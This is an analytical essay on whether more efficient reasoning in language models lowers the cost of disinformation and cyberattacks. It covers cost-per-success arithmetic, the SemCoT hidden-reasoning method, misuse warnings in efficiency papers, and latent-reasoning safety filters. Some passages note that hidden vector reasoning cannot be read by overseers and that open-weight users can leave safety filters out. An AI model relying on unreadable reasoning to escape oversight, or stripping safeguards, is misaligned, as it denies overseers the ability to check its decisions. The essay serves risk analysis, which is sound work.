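# Cheaper reasoning in language models as a misuse risk: disinformation, automated cyberattacks and the pace of safety evaluation

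## What the concern is and how reasoning is paid for

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. These steps make it more accurate on mathematics, programming and other problems where each result depends on the one before, but each step takes computation, which costs money. An active field of research, usually called efficient reasoning, tries to get the same answers with less computation. This would reduce energy use, speed up replies, and give access to people with little money or weak hardware. It would also lower costs for anyone who runs a model, including people who spread disinformation (false content spread on purpose) or break into computers. Some researchers in the field acknowledge this, including He, Zheng and colleagues in *SemCoT* (2025).

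The concern sounds like a single claim. It contains three, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. Efficiency lowers the cost of a unit of reasoning.
2. That cost is what holds misuse back.
3. Safeguards and evaluations do not keep up with the spread of cheaper models.

Prices and measurements are enough to establish whether reasoning is getting cheaper. It is harder to establish whether the cost of reasoning limits misuse, because that depends on what else a propagandist or an attacker has to pay for. If computation was never their main expense, a tenfold saving on it changes little for them. The claim about safeguards depends on whether developers and governments test a model, and prepare for what it can do, before people who mean harm can afford to run it.

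### Tokens, chains of thought and inference

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Companies that rent out models charge per million tokens, with a higher rate for the text the model produces than for the text the customer sends. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed the small model gpt-5.6-luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and the flagship gpt-6-astra at $10 and $50. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a competing top model, lists $8 and $40.

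Inference means running a trained model, and training is the computation that produces the model. A developer trains a model once but runs inference for every question. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) note in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that for the most advanced models, inference often uses far more computation in total than training. A model normally produces tokens one at a time, with a pass through the network for each. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate that a pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter (a number the model acquires in training), plus an amount that grows with the length of the text so far. On that estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters needs at least 140 billion operations per token, and a 10,000-token answer needs 10,000 passes.

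Earlier chat models mostly went straight to the answer. In 2022 researchers showed that asking a model to write out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, improved its results on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had trained its o1 models to routinely produce long chains of thought in which they try out strategies and correct mistakes. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, most providers now sell the length of the chain as an "effort" setting.

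The chain is usually much longer than the answer. According to OpenAI's programming guide, *Reasoning models*, a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Customers do not see these tokens but pay for them at the output rate. The guide's sample bill lists 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 for reasoning and 162 for the visible reply. At $50 per million tokens, that output would cost about six cents, including about five for reasoning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much output with extended thinking switched on. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) found in *The Reasoning Tax* that hidden reasoning often accounts for most of what a customer spends on inference.

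Whether the extra tokens are worth paying for depends on the task. Wani and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning and found the best returns on work such as competition mathematics and programming, where each step constrains the next. Returns were poor on tests of recalled knowledge, since reasoning can't supply a missing fact. Finding a flaw in a program is step-by-step work, but writing a misleading post mostly isn't, so a disinformation campaign may have little use for long chains of reasoning.

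Agents add a further cost. An agent is a model that works on a task over many calls, using tools such as a command line, and it processes the growing history of the task again with each call. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varied the effort setting of eight models while holding the tasks fixed. On programming tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, higher effort raised the mean cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Charges for input alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60, because the agent made about twice as many calls. Turning reasoning off did not always save money. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls on tasks where it had needed 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. For an agent, cheaper reasoning therefore has to mean a cheaper run overall, which shorter reasoning within each call may not achieve.

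### Where the savings come from

The cost of reasoning is the number of tokens, times the computation per token, times the price of computation. Researchers and companies have found ways to reduce all three, and *Efficient Reasoning Models* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2025) surveys several of these methods.

- **Shorter chains:** developers train or instruct a model to write fewer steps, and one prompt in the survey, which allows at most five words per step, cut GPT-4o's token use on school mathematics by a factor of 4.7.
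- **Implicit reasoning:** the model carries its intermediate steps in internal vectors (long lists of numbers) and does not write them out as text.
- **Distillation:** developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one.
- **Quantization:** engineers store the parameters with fewer bits, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and according to *Stop Overthinking* (2025), another survey, reasoning ability survives this very well.
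- **Better serving software:** providers get more out of the same machines, for instance by reusing work on text that the model has already processed, which OpenAI sells at a tenth of the normal input rate on its newest models.
- **Better chips:** manufacturers replace general-purpose graphics processors with designs made for inference.

Who can use these methods depends on who holds the model. A customer who rents one gets only the savings the provider passes on, and the provider can refuse requests or close the account. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it outside its maker's control. Users can then quantize it, distil it or move it to a cheaper machine without asking anyone. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that releasing parameters lets others use a model without paying to train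 it, and that the release can't be reversed. Inference is the only computing cost these users have left, so they benefit directly from efficiency gains.

### Cost per success

A low price per token is worth little if the model keeps failing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore looks at cost per success in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For a single kind of task it comes to:

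cost per success = (tokens per attempt × price per token) ÷ success rate

Where input and output have different prices, the part in brackets is the sum of the two charges. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) explains the division by R. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability R, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average, and each attempt has the same expected cost. If the model cannot do the task, R is zero and the cost per success is infinite, no matter how cheap tokens are or how efficiently the model uses them.

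In an invented example, a school wants an exam timetable in which no pupil has two exams at once. A reasoning model uses 20,000 tokens per attempt at $10 per million, so an attempt costs $0.20. Half of its timetables work, so a working timetable costs $0.40. A new method cuts the reasoning to 4,000 tokens, but now only 40% of the timetables work. An attempt costs $0.04 and a working timetable $0.10. The reasoning is five times shorter, but the cost per working timetable falls only fourfold because accuracy also drops slightly. The school might also try a small model at $1 per million tokens. If that model uses 60,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, an attempt costs only $0.06, but a working timetable costs $0.60, more than the first model's original $0.40.

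That last case is common. *OckBench* (2025), a test of reasoning efficiency, uses the term "Overthinking Tax" for what happens when models that look cheap by size or price per token become expensive through long reasoning chains that yield little. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, cites earlier work in which ranking models by list price gave the wrong order of actual cost in about a third of 336 comparisons. Moon also tested models on 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics contest. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at an average of 2.3 cents per call, or 2.5 cents per correct answer. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30, at 21.6 cents each. Terra is the better buy for most purposes, but someone who needs the other two problems solved has to pay for Fable.

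Cost per success also depends on the token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may spend on one attempt. If the budget is very small, the model rarely finishes, so each success is expensive. AISI observed that when the budget is very large, the extra money goes into attempts that can no longer succeed. A fair comparison of two models sets each model's budget near the level where its cost per success is lowest.

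### The share rule

So far the school has paid only for tokens, but someone also has to check each timetable. Suppose this takes five minutes of a secretary's time at $30 an hour, or $2.50 per attempt. With the original model, the school checks two timetables per success and pays $5.00 for checking and $0.40 for reasoning, or $5.40 in all. With the shorter chain, it checks two and a half on average and pays $6.25 for checking and $0.10 for reasoning, or $6.35 in all. Each successful timetable therefore costs $0.95 more, even though the reasoning for it costs a quarter as much.

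The general rule is simple. Let C be the total cost of an undertaking and s the share of it that goes on reasoning. Reasoning then costs sC and everything else costs (1 − s)C. If reasoning becomes k times cheaper and nothing else changes, the new total is (1 − s)C + sC/k. As a fraction of the old total, that is:

(1 − s) + s/k

Suppose k = 10. If reasoning is 10% of the cost, the total falls to 0.90 + 0.01 = 0.91 of what it was, a saving of 9%. If reasoning is 90% of the cost, the total falls to 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19, a saving of 81%. Even free reasoning would save only 10% in the first case. Whether the concern is right therefore depends on s, reasoning's share of the cost. That share has to be worked out for each campaign or attack from what its organizers pay for computation and what they pay for people, accounts, equipment and access.

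The s in the rule is reasoning's share of the total cost, not the share of the model bill that Wani and colleagues measured. In the school's original budget, reasoning was the whole of the model bill but 7% of the cost of a timetable.

The share s also falls as reasoning gets cheaper. After a tenfold saving, the operation that started at 90% spends only about 47% of its reduced budget on reasoning. That first saving cuts the total budget by 81%, to 0.19 of the original. A second tenfold saving cuts what remains by only 43%, to 0.109 of the original, because the other costs have not fallen.

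The best objection to the rule is that it assumes nothing else changes, which may be false. Once reasoning is cheap enough, the school can have a second model check the timetables instead of the secretary. Checking, which looked like a fixed cost, then becomes part of the cost that efficiency reduces, so the rule, applied to the old budget, understates the saving. The same could well happen in misuse wherever a model can take over people's work. So it is worth asking in each case which of the other costs are for work a model could do. Some things look hard for a model to replace, such as an audience that trusts the source.

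### Cheaper, more, or new people

Cheaper reasoning can change misuse in different ways, some worse than others. Suppose an operation costs $10,000 and reasoning becomes ten times cheaper. The operation would then cost $9,100 if reasoning made up 10% of the original cost, and $1,900 if it made up 90%.

The people behind it may do exactly what they did before and keep the savings, which causes no additional harm to anyone else. Or they may spend the same $10,000 and do more, about 1.1 times as much in the one case and 5.3 times in the other. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues expect something like this for inference in general and compare it to the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. For misuse, these multiples are upper limits, because a campaign can run out of readers, or an attacker out of victims worth targeting, before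 the money is gone.

The saving may also bring in new people. If reasoning is 10% of the cost, the only newcomers are those who had between $9,100 and $10,000 to spend, which is hardly anyone. If it is 90%, anyone with more than $1,900 can now afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, a term that Tucker and colleagues had used in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). Pilz and colleagues also describe a performance effect, in which those who already had the money get better results for it. Both papers are about building models, and Pilz and colleagues leave inference aside, but the argument carries over fairly well. It also applies to defense, because large, well-funded developers tend to reach a new capability first and can use it to find and fix weaknesses before it becomes cheap enough for everyone else. How much this helps depends on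 how long the gap lasts and whether anyone uses it.

These outcomes would leave different evidence. If existing groups only save money, the number of attacks or false posts stays flat. If they do more, volume rises but the methods and culprits stay familiar. If newcomers join them, people with little skill and no record of such activity would do things that used to take a funded team. Money may have been only one of several obstacles for these newcomers.

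## SemCoT, a faster reasoning method whose authors warned of misuse

SemCoT is a method for implicit reasoning, which keeps a model's intermediate steps in internal vectors. He et al., at the University of Virginia and LinkedIn, published it in October 2025. They measured a speed-up and warned that faster reasoning could help people do harm, so readers can check the warning against the measurement.

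SemCoT is meant to cut the unnecessary text that language models write while reasoning. On a school mathematics question, GPT-4o may write about 500 tokens and take up to 21 seconds to reach an answer of two to four tokens.

### How SemCoT works

A language model converts every token it reads into a vector and computes only with vectors. When it reasons in writing, it turns the result of each pass back into a token, adds that token to the text and starts the next pass. Implicit reasoning skips the conversion back into tokens. The model receives a few vectors that don't correspond to particular words, and then answers.

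He and colleagues saw two weaknesses in earlier methods of this kind. The vectors often lost the meaning of the reasoning they replaced, because it is hard to compare a vector with a sentence and correct the difference. The large model also usually had to produce the vectors itself, which is slow. SemCoT adds a network that compares the meaning of the vectors with that of the written reasoning, and a small model that produces the vectors instead of the large one.

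The comparing network is a sentence transformer, which turns a whole passage into one vector so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Ready-made sentence transformers can't handle another model's internal vectors, so He and colleagues built their own from the middle five layers of the large model. They added a layer that merges the vectors of a passage into one and another that shrinks the result to 768 numbers. For training data they took worked solutions (R) and had GPT-4o-mini condense each one into a short version (S). The loss for pair i, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

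−log [ exp(sim(Rᵢ, Sᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sim(Rᵢ, Sⱼ)/τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest wrong matches. The loss falls when a solution is closer to its own short version than to the short versions of solutions to other problems.

The small model is a cut-down relative of the large one. For Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, it is a pruned version with 1.3 billion. He and colleagues chose a relative because its vectors should be arranged much like those of the large model, so that a linear map (in essence, multiplication by one matrix) can carry them across. At run time, SemCoT works as follows:

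1. The program adds one or more placeholder tokens to the end of the question.
2. The small model processes the question and the placeholders.
3. The linear map converts the small model's vectors at the placeholders into vectors that the large model can use.
4. The large model takes in the question followed by those vectors, and writes only the answer.

He and colleagues train the small model and the linear map together, with a loss that has two parts:

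total loss = λ × meaning loss + (1 − λ) × answer loss

The answer loss is high when the large model gives the correct answer a low probability. The meaning loss is the negative of the similarity between the hidden reasoning and the worked solution, as the sentence transformer measures it. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With the answer loss alone, the small model could learn any vectors that produce right answers. The meaning loss pushes it towards vectors that resemble the worked solution.

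### What the experiment found

He and colleagues tested SemCoT on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open-weight models from 2023. Three of their five datasets contain school arithmetic problems (GSM8K, SVAMP and MultiArith). CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and in CoinFlip the model has to track whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone.

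The SemCoT paper compares its method with five other ways to replace written reasoning. Pause inserts identical filler tokens. ICoT-SI and COCONUT gradually remove the written steps during training. CODI trains a model to match its own results from written reasoning, and SoftCoT, like SemCoT, gets the hidden reasoning from a small model. Every method used one hidden token at test time and at most thirty tokens for the answer. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the time per success, calculated as seconds per query divided by accuracy.

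| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per query | Seconds per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 3.00% | 1.60 | 53.3 |
| Pause | 4.33% | 1.46 | 33.7 |
| ICoT-SI | 4.50% | 1.48 | 32.9 |
| CODI | 5.00% | 1.59 | 31.8 |
| SoftCoT | 8.83% | 1.05 | 11.9 |
| SemCoT | 9.83% | 1.02 | 10.4 |

SemCoT takes about a fifth as much time per correct answer as COCONUT, but only 13% less time than SoftCoT. The one-point difference in accuracy between SemCoT and SoftCoT is about as large as the standard deviation of SoftCoT's runs. SoftCoT therefore already provided most of the gain over COCONUT on this dataset.

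SemCoT was the most accurate method in six of the ten combinations of model and dataset and tied for first in a seventh. Its worst result against CODI was on coin flips with Llama-2-7B, where it scored 87% to CODI's 97% and its accuracy varied widely from run to run.

Neither the main results nor the appendix compares SemCoT with the same two models reasoning in ordinary written text, which is the comparison that matters most for the cost of reasoning. He and colleagues aim to save time while keeping as much of the accuracy of written reasoning as possible, but no figure in the paper shows how much accuracy SemCoT kept or how much time it saved. An accuracy of 9.83% could be close to what Llama-2-7B achieves with written reasoning or far below it.

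That score is poor compared with those of newer models. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports GSM8K scores of about 75% to 85% for models with only 1.5 billion parameters, which write roughly 800 to 2,100 tokens per problem. Those models are more recent and built for mathematics, so the comparison isn't a fair test of SemCoT's technique. But anyone who wants to solve school mathematics problems with little computation has a much better option than SemCoT on Llama-2-7B.

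It is also unclear how much reasoning the hidden vectors contain, if any. He and colleagues reworded each of three questions twenty times and found that SemCoT's vectors for the rewordings lay closer together than COCONUT's. This shows that the vectors are consistent, but they could be consistent without encoding the steps of a solution. Accuracy also fell as the researchers allowed more hidden tokens at test time, which they take as a sign that one vector is enough to hold the reasoning. The vector may instead work more like a hint about the answer. In either case, a person or program overseeing the model cannot read this kind of hidden reasoning.

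### What the gain could change for an attacker

SemCoT needs access to the large model's internals, so an attacker could apply it only to an open-weight model. If the attacker paid $3 an hour for a graphics processor like the ones in the experiment and sent the model a million questions, one at a time, COCONUT would cost about $1,333 at 1.60 seconds per question, and SemCoT would cost $850. Few disinformation campaigns or cyberattacks depend on saving $483 per million questions, and processing many questions at once would reduce both costs.

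A propagandist would gain even less than this suggests. SemCoT shortens only the reasoning before an answer, so a 200-word post still takes about 270 tokens, each requiring one pass of the large model. The answers in the experiment were very short, which is the most favourable case for the method.

Breaking into a computer does take long reasoning, because an attacker's agent has to read the output of its tools, form a plan and revise it many times. He and colleagues tested only single questions with short answers, and they acknowledge that very long chains remain unexplored. A model that gets nine out of ten school problems wrong would rarely complete a break-in, so each success would be very expensive. The small model also has to be trained on worked solutions. The training sets had between 420 and 20,000 examples, and an attacker would have to find or produce a comparable set for break-ins.

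The result would matter far more if the technique worked on the strongest models. Reasoning made up 86% of the output charge in OpenAI's sample bill, and a hidden vector that replaced all of it without losing accuracy would save nearly that much. That would be a large saving for anyone running an open-weight model capable of carrying out attacks, but SemCoT gives no evidence that this is possible. The experiment supports the claim that efficiency research lowers the cost of reasoning, though only relative to other hidden-reasoning methods. It doesn't show whether that cost keeps anyone from misusing models.

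### Warnings in efficiency papers

He and colleagues nevertheless take the possibility seriously in their broader impact statement, a short appendix on how the work could affect society. They expect lower energy use, reasoning on mobile devices and in poorer regions, and faster support for medical and emergency decisions. But they warn that malicious actors could use efficient reasoning at scale "for generating misinformation or conducting automated cyberattacks". (Misinformation, unlike disinformation, need not be deliberate.) They add that efficiency might speed up the deployment of AI systems before adequate safety measures exist. The only remedy they propose is "responsible deployment practices".

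In the same document, He and colleagues are much less worried when they fill in the checklist that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has authors attach to their papers. Under ethics, they describe their work as "without apparent ethical concerns" and write that the methods present no obvious risks of harm. Both answers can be defended, since a remote risk need not be obvious, but the researchers don't explain how the two fit together.

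Similar warnings appear in efficiency papers from 2026, whose savings vary widely. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that models often settle on an answer long before they stop writing. This happened about a third of the way through the chain on easy problems and a little past the middle on hard ones. Their method detects the moment and ends the chain soon after, which removed about a tenth of the tokens and lowered accuracy by roughly one percentage point. They acknowledge that efficiency could lower the barrier to "large-scale misinformation generation". In the next paragraph they call reduced computation the primary impact of the work, citing benefits for the environment and for researchers with few resources, but they don't explain why they rank the effects this way.

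Liang and Kawaguchi (2026) are more specific about the harm in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*. After each step, their controller decides whether to accept the current answer, fall back on a more conservative one or continue reasoning. It used about 30% less computation than the best fixed rule in one setting and 16% less in another. They warn of more automated exam solving, spam and disinformation. This focus is sensible because all three depend on volume, and saving computation on each item adds up only for someone who produces many items. In their checklist, they refer to mitigations in the statement that contains this warning, but it lists none.

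Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) at Qualcomm raise a different concern in *Beyond the Frontier*. Many reasoning systems write several partial solutions, score them with a second model and permanently discard the weak ones. Because the scores are often wrong, Tran and colleagues let the system return to discarded attempts. Their two variants used 37% and 49% fewer tokens on average than strong rival methods. They warn that better reasoning could speed up the production of convincing but incorrect output when the scoring model is unreliable. They add that total computation could rise despite the savings if people use the systems more, which is the Jevons paradox again.

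Yu and colleagues blend the parameters of a model that reasons at length with those of one that answers briefly, and they report outputs up to 93.1% shorter. On average over six mathematics tests, their best 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote 2,126 tokens, compared with 5,276 for the long-reasoning model, and was slightly more accurate. Their checklist statement is the oddest because they warn there of a risk that the paper itself doesn't discuss. They answer "No" to the question of whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. In the explanation they name "the dual-use risk" as a notable omission, since more efficient reasoning could make it easier to generate deceptive or harmful content. They even include a recommendation that the authors add a section on the subject.

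None of these groups measured the risk. They tested their methods mostly on mathematics, with some science, logic and everyday knowledge, and did not estimate what a false post or a break-in costs, how much of that cost is reasoning, or who would attempt one if it became cheaper. Several groups naming the same dangers does not make those dangers more likely. The NeurIPS guidance for this part of the checklist gives disinformation and fake profiles as examples of harmful use, so authors who need a negative impact can use one of these.

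### Whether a general method needs a warning

The same guidance also gives a reason to leave the warning out. NeurIPS expects authors to mention a harmful application when there is a "direct path" to it. For example, they may point out that better quality in generated images or text could help people make deepfakes for disinformation. But they need not point out that a generic method for optimizing neural networks could let people train deepfake models faster. The guidance also lists "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" among possible remedies for harm.

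SemCoT seems to be exempt, because its design would speed up homework and malware in much the same way. One could object that the NeurIPS example concerns faster training, while SemCoT makes each use of a finished model cheaper, which is closer to what a spammer pays for. Even so, using hidden vectors to reason about school arithmetic does not lead directly to computer break-ins. A warning attached to every general improvement would also tell readers very little, because it would be the same each time.

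The argument against the exemption is that small savings accumulate. If ten papers each remove a tenth of the tokens and the savings multiply, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original tokens remain. Each group could truthfully write that its own contribution changes little for an attacker, even though together they have cut token use by almost two thirds. On this view, the exemption guarantees that nobody discusses the risk, because no single paper saves enough to fall outside it.

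That calculation probably overstates the combined effect, because many methods remove the same waste. Xu and colleagues cut the end off a written chain of reasoning, which can't be done with SemCoT because it doesn't produce one. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) saved over 40% of tokens on one benchmark by switching reasoning off for questions where a quick answer would probably do. Those are likely to be the easy questions, on which Xu and colleagues found the most unnecessary text. Adding up the savings reported in separate papers therefore can't establish how much cheaper reasoning has become. The yearly fall in the price of a given level of performance is better evidence, since it includes the effect of whatever methods developers adopted.

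The NeurIPS rule is reasonable for deciding what one paper should contain, but it doesn't show that the accumulated saving in computation is harmless. No single group of authors causes or controls that effect, so a paragraph in an appendix is a poor way to deal with it. The SemCoT paper came with both code and a warning about misuse. Withholding the code would not have stopped anyone from using hidden reasoning, because other groups had already published similar methods, including SoftCoT, which was about as fast though often much less accurate. Companies that decide whether to release a capable model, and with what safeguards, have much more influence than these researchers over what people can do with cheap reasoning.

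### Cheaper safety filters

Defenders can use the same technique. Many providers place a safety filter, or guardrail, in front of a model to catch harmful requests. Filters that reason before they decide can judge indirect or ambiguous requests better, but writing out the reasoning delays every message. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a filter that reasons in vectors instead of text.

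Islam and colleagues began with an existing filter that writes three short texts about each request: the most plausible innocent reading, the most plausible harmful one, and a comparison of the two. Their own filter, LR-GUARD, replaces these texts with 32 learned tokens, eight for each reading and sixteen for the comparison, which the model processes in a single pass. In training, they push LR-GUARD's vectors for each stage towards the original filter's vectors for the same stage, much as He and colleagues use worked solutions.

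Unlike the SemCoT experiment, this one includes written reasoning as a baseline. The original filter took 9.8 seconds per request and LR-GUARD took 0.5, making it 19.4 times as fast. With fifty requests processed together, it was 10.9 times as fast. On the dataset used for the timing, the F1 score (which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of alarms that were correct) fell only from 89.1 to 88.9. LR-GUARD scored higher than the original in six of nine combinations of training and test data. Hidden reasoning can therefore replace written reasoning with little or no loss of accuracy when the task is to label requests safe or unsafe. The SemCoT experiment did not show as much for arithmetic, but a safe-or-unsafe label is also a much simpler output than a working attack.

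Islam and colleagues also address part of the oversight problem. A second component can reconstruct the three texts when someone asks for them, and even then the filter is 3.5 times as fast as the original. The reconstructed text only partly replaces a record of the decision, because the researchers trained the component to imitate what the original filter would have written. They also tested the hidden vectors by replacing them with vectors from other requests. Vectors from a request with the opposite label generally lowered the filter's confidence in the right answer, so the vectors influence the decision.

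Few providers would make every user wait ten seconds for a safety check, but half a second is tolerable for many purposes. The lower cost also makes it easier to check every message instead of a sample. Islam and colleagues cite three other groups, who report that their filters with hidden reasoning run about 9 to 13 times as fast as versions that write their reasoning out.

How much a filter helps depends on who controls the model. A company that rents out a model can put a filter in front of it that customers can't remove, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can adopt the faster reasoning and leave the filter out.

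## How fast the price of a given level of reasoning has fallen

The market price of a fixed level of ability has fallen fast. Estimates of the yearly drop range from less than twofold to 900-fold, largely because researchers measure different things. Prices of the newest and strongest models have fallen much more slowly.

### Measuring the price of a fixed capability

Researchers usually choose a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. For each date they find the cheapest model on sale that reaches the score, and then they fit a trend to those prices. Prices tend to fall by proportions rather than fixed amounts, so the trend is a straight line in the logarithm of the price:

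ln(price) = a − b × t

With t in years, the price falls by a factor of eᵇ each year.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, applied this method to six benchmarks in 2025. One was GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored 33%. The table lists each model that in turn became the cheapest to score at least 33%. The prices are for a mix of three input tokens to every output token.

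| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line shows the price falling 40-fold per year, but comparing only the first and last prices gives a 312-fold fall in 21 months, or about 27-fold per year. Almost all of the fall had happened by May 2024, and the price hardly fell in the next seven months.

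Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50. The fastest falls began after January 2024, and some cover only a few months. For example, the price of matching GPT-4o on a set of mathematics problems fell from $7.50 to $0.12 between May and December 2024. A yearly rate based on those seven months assumes that the price would keep falling at the same rate for another five, and Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls may not persist.

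Benchmarks can also make cheap models look better than they are. Developers may accidentally train on the test questions or tailor the training to the test, so a small model can match GPT-4's score without being as useful. Epoch AI left out reasoning models, whose long answers make price per token a misleading comparison.

### Algorithms, hardware and competition

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) accounted for reasoning models by calculating the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens the model used by its price per token at the time, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. From the remaining models, they estimated how the cost of achieving a given score changed over time.

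Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of a given level of performance fell 5.3-fold per year on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on competition mathematics and 4.7-fold on the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. They summarize this as roughly 5 to 10 times per year. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA Diamond. The software estimate rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes an increase in cost.

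They then use open-weight models to split the fall among hardware, algorithms and competition. Any company can offer an open-weight model, so nobody can charge much more than it costs to run, and a fall in its price should mostly reflect better technology. These prices fell about 4.6-fold per year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a little over 3 for algorithms. Prices fell faster across all models than across open-weight ones, and the difference suggests the effect of competition. Dividing the published figures gives a factor of about 1.2 for science and 2.5 for mathematics. For the science questions, the three factors multiply to the total: 1.15 × 1.43 × 3.22 ≈ 5.3.

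The figure for algorithms is whatever remains after accounting for the other two, so it includes any error in them. It also covers much more than methods for shortening a chain of thought, including better training data and distillation. Part of it reflects costs that developers have shifted from inference to training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training computation saves roughly a factor of ten at inference. Someone who downloads the finished model gets the cheaper inference without paying for the training.

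### Why the newest models stay expensive

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) uses 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 to fit a separate trend for each price tier, instead of tracking the price of a fixed score. Prices halved every 1.1 years among economy models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. Among flagship models the fitted halving time was 3.6 years, but the trend explained only 3% of the variation, so there was almost no steady decline.

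Part of this result follows from how Du defined the tiers. A flagship costs more than $5 per million input tokens, and a model that drops below that price leaves the group, so the tier's price can't fall very far. List prices have fallen, but slowly. By Du's figures, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, gives $5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's top model in June 2026, the same as for its predecessor. That is a sixfold fall in about three and a quarter years, or 1.7-fold per year, well below the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues found at a fixed score. The flagship price has since risen, with the newer GPT-6 Astra at $10 in OpenAI's September 2026 price list.

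Du also found that reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much per token as other models. This is an average over four quarters, and the ratio varied widely between them. It was 83 in the third quarter of 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had little competition, and about 0.5 in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model at $0.55, compared with $15 for o1. Du concludes that the premium came from market power and not from the cost of reasoning. DeepSeek's model may have been cheaper to run, so its low price doesn't prove this, but it does show that the premium can disappear quickly.

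Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given score fell while, in the same data, the cost of running the best available models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold per year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. The two trends are compatible because each year's best model is a different product. Its maker can charge a high price until a cheaper model catches up, and by then the maker has usually released something better.

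*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found that budget models matched the previous quarter's flagship models on most benchmarks of agent and professional work. Someone whose scheme needs only last year's abilities therefore benefits from nearly the whole fall in price, much more than someone who needs the newest model.

### Prices in the second half of 2026

The most recent estimate for fixed scores shows a faster fall in price than that of Gundlach and colleagues. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold per year, and had slowed to 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly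 charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

In Roodman and Bye's main example, an o3 model from January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, which they put at a 725-fold drop. Much of the drop may come from a single business decision by OpenAI to cut Luna's price. According to Woolf, OpenAI announced Luna in June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and lowered this to $0.20 on July 30. The dates suggest that Roodman and Bye used the lower price. At the original price, the drop would have been about 145-fold. An OpenAI chart that Woolf reproduces shows that without the cut, Luna would have offered less quality for the money than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

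CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026) estimates, from measured costs per task, that the price of a given level of reasoning fell about 30-fold over the previous year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much smaller fall in the price per token at constant quality, using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks. That price fell by about 40% per year, a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall at all in the last six months of that period.

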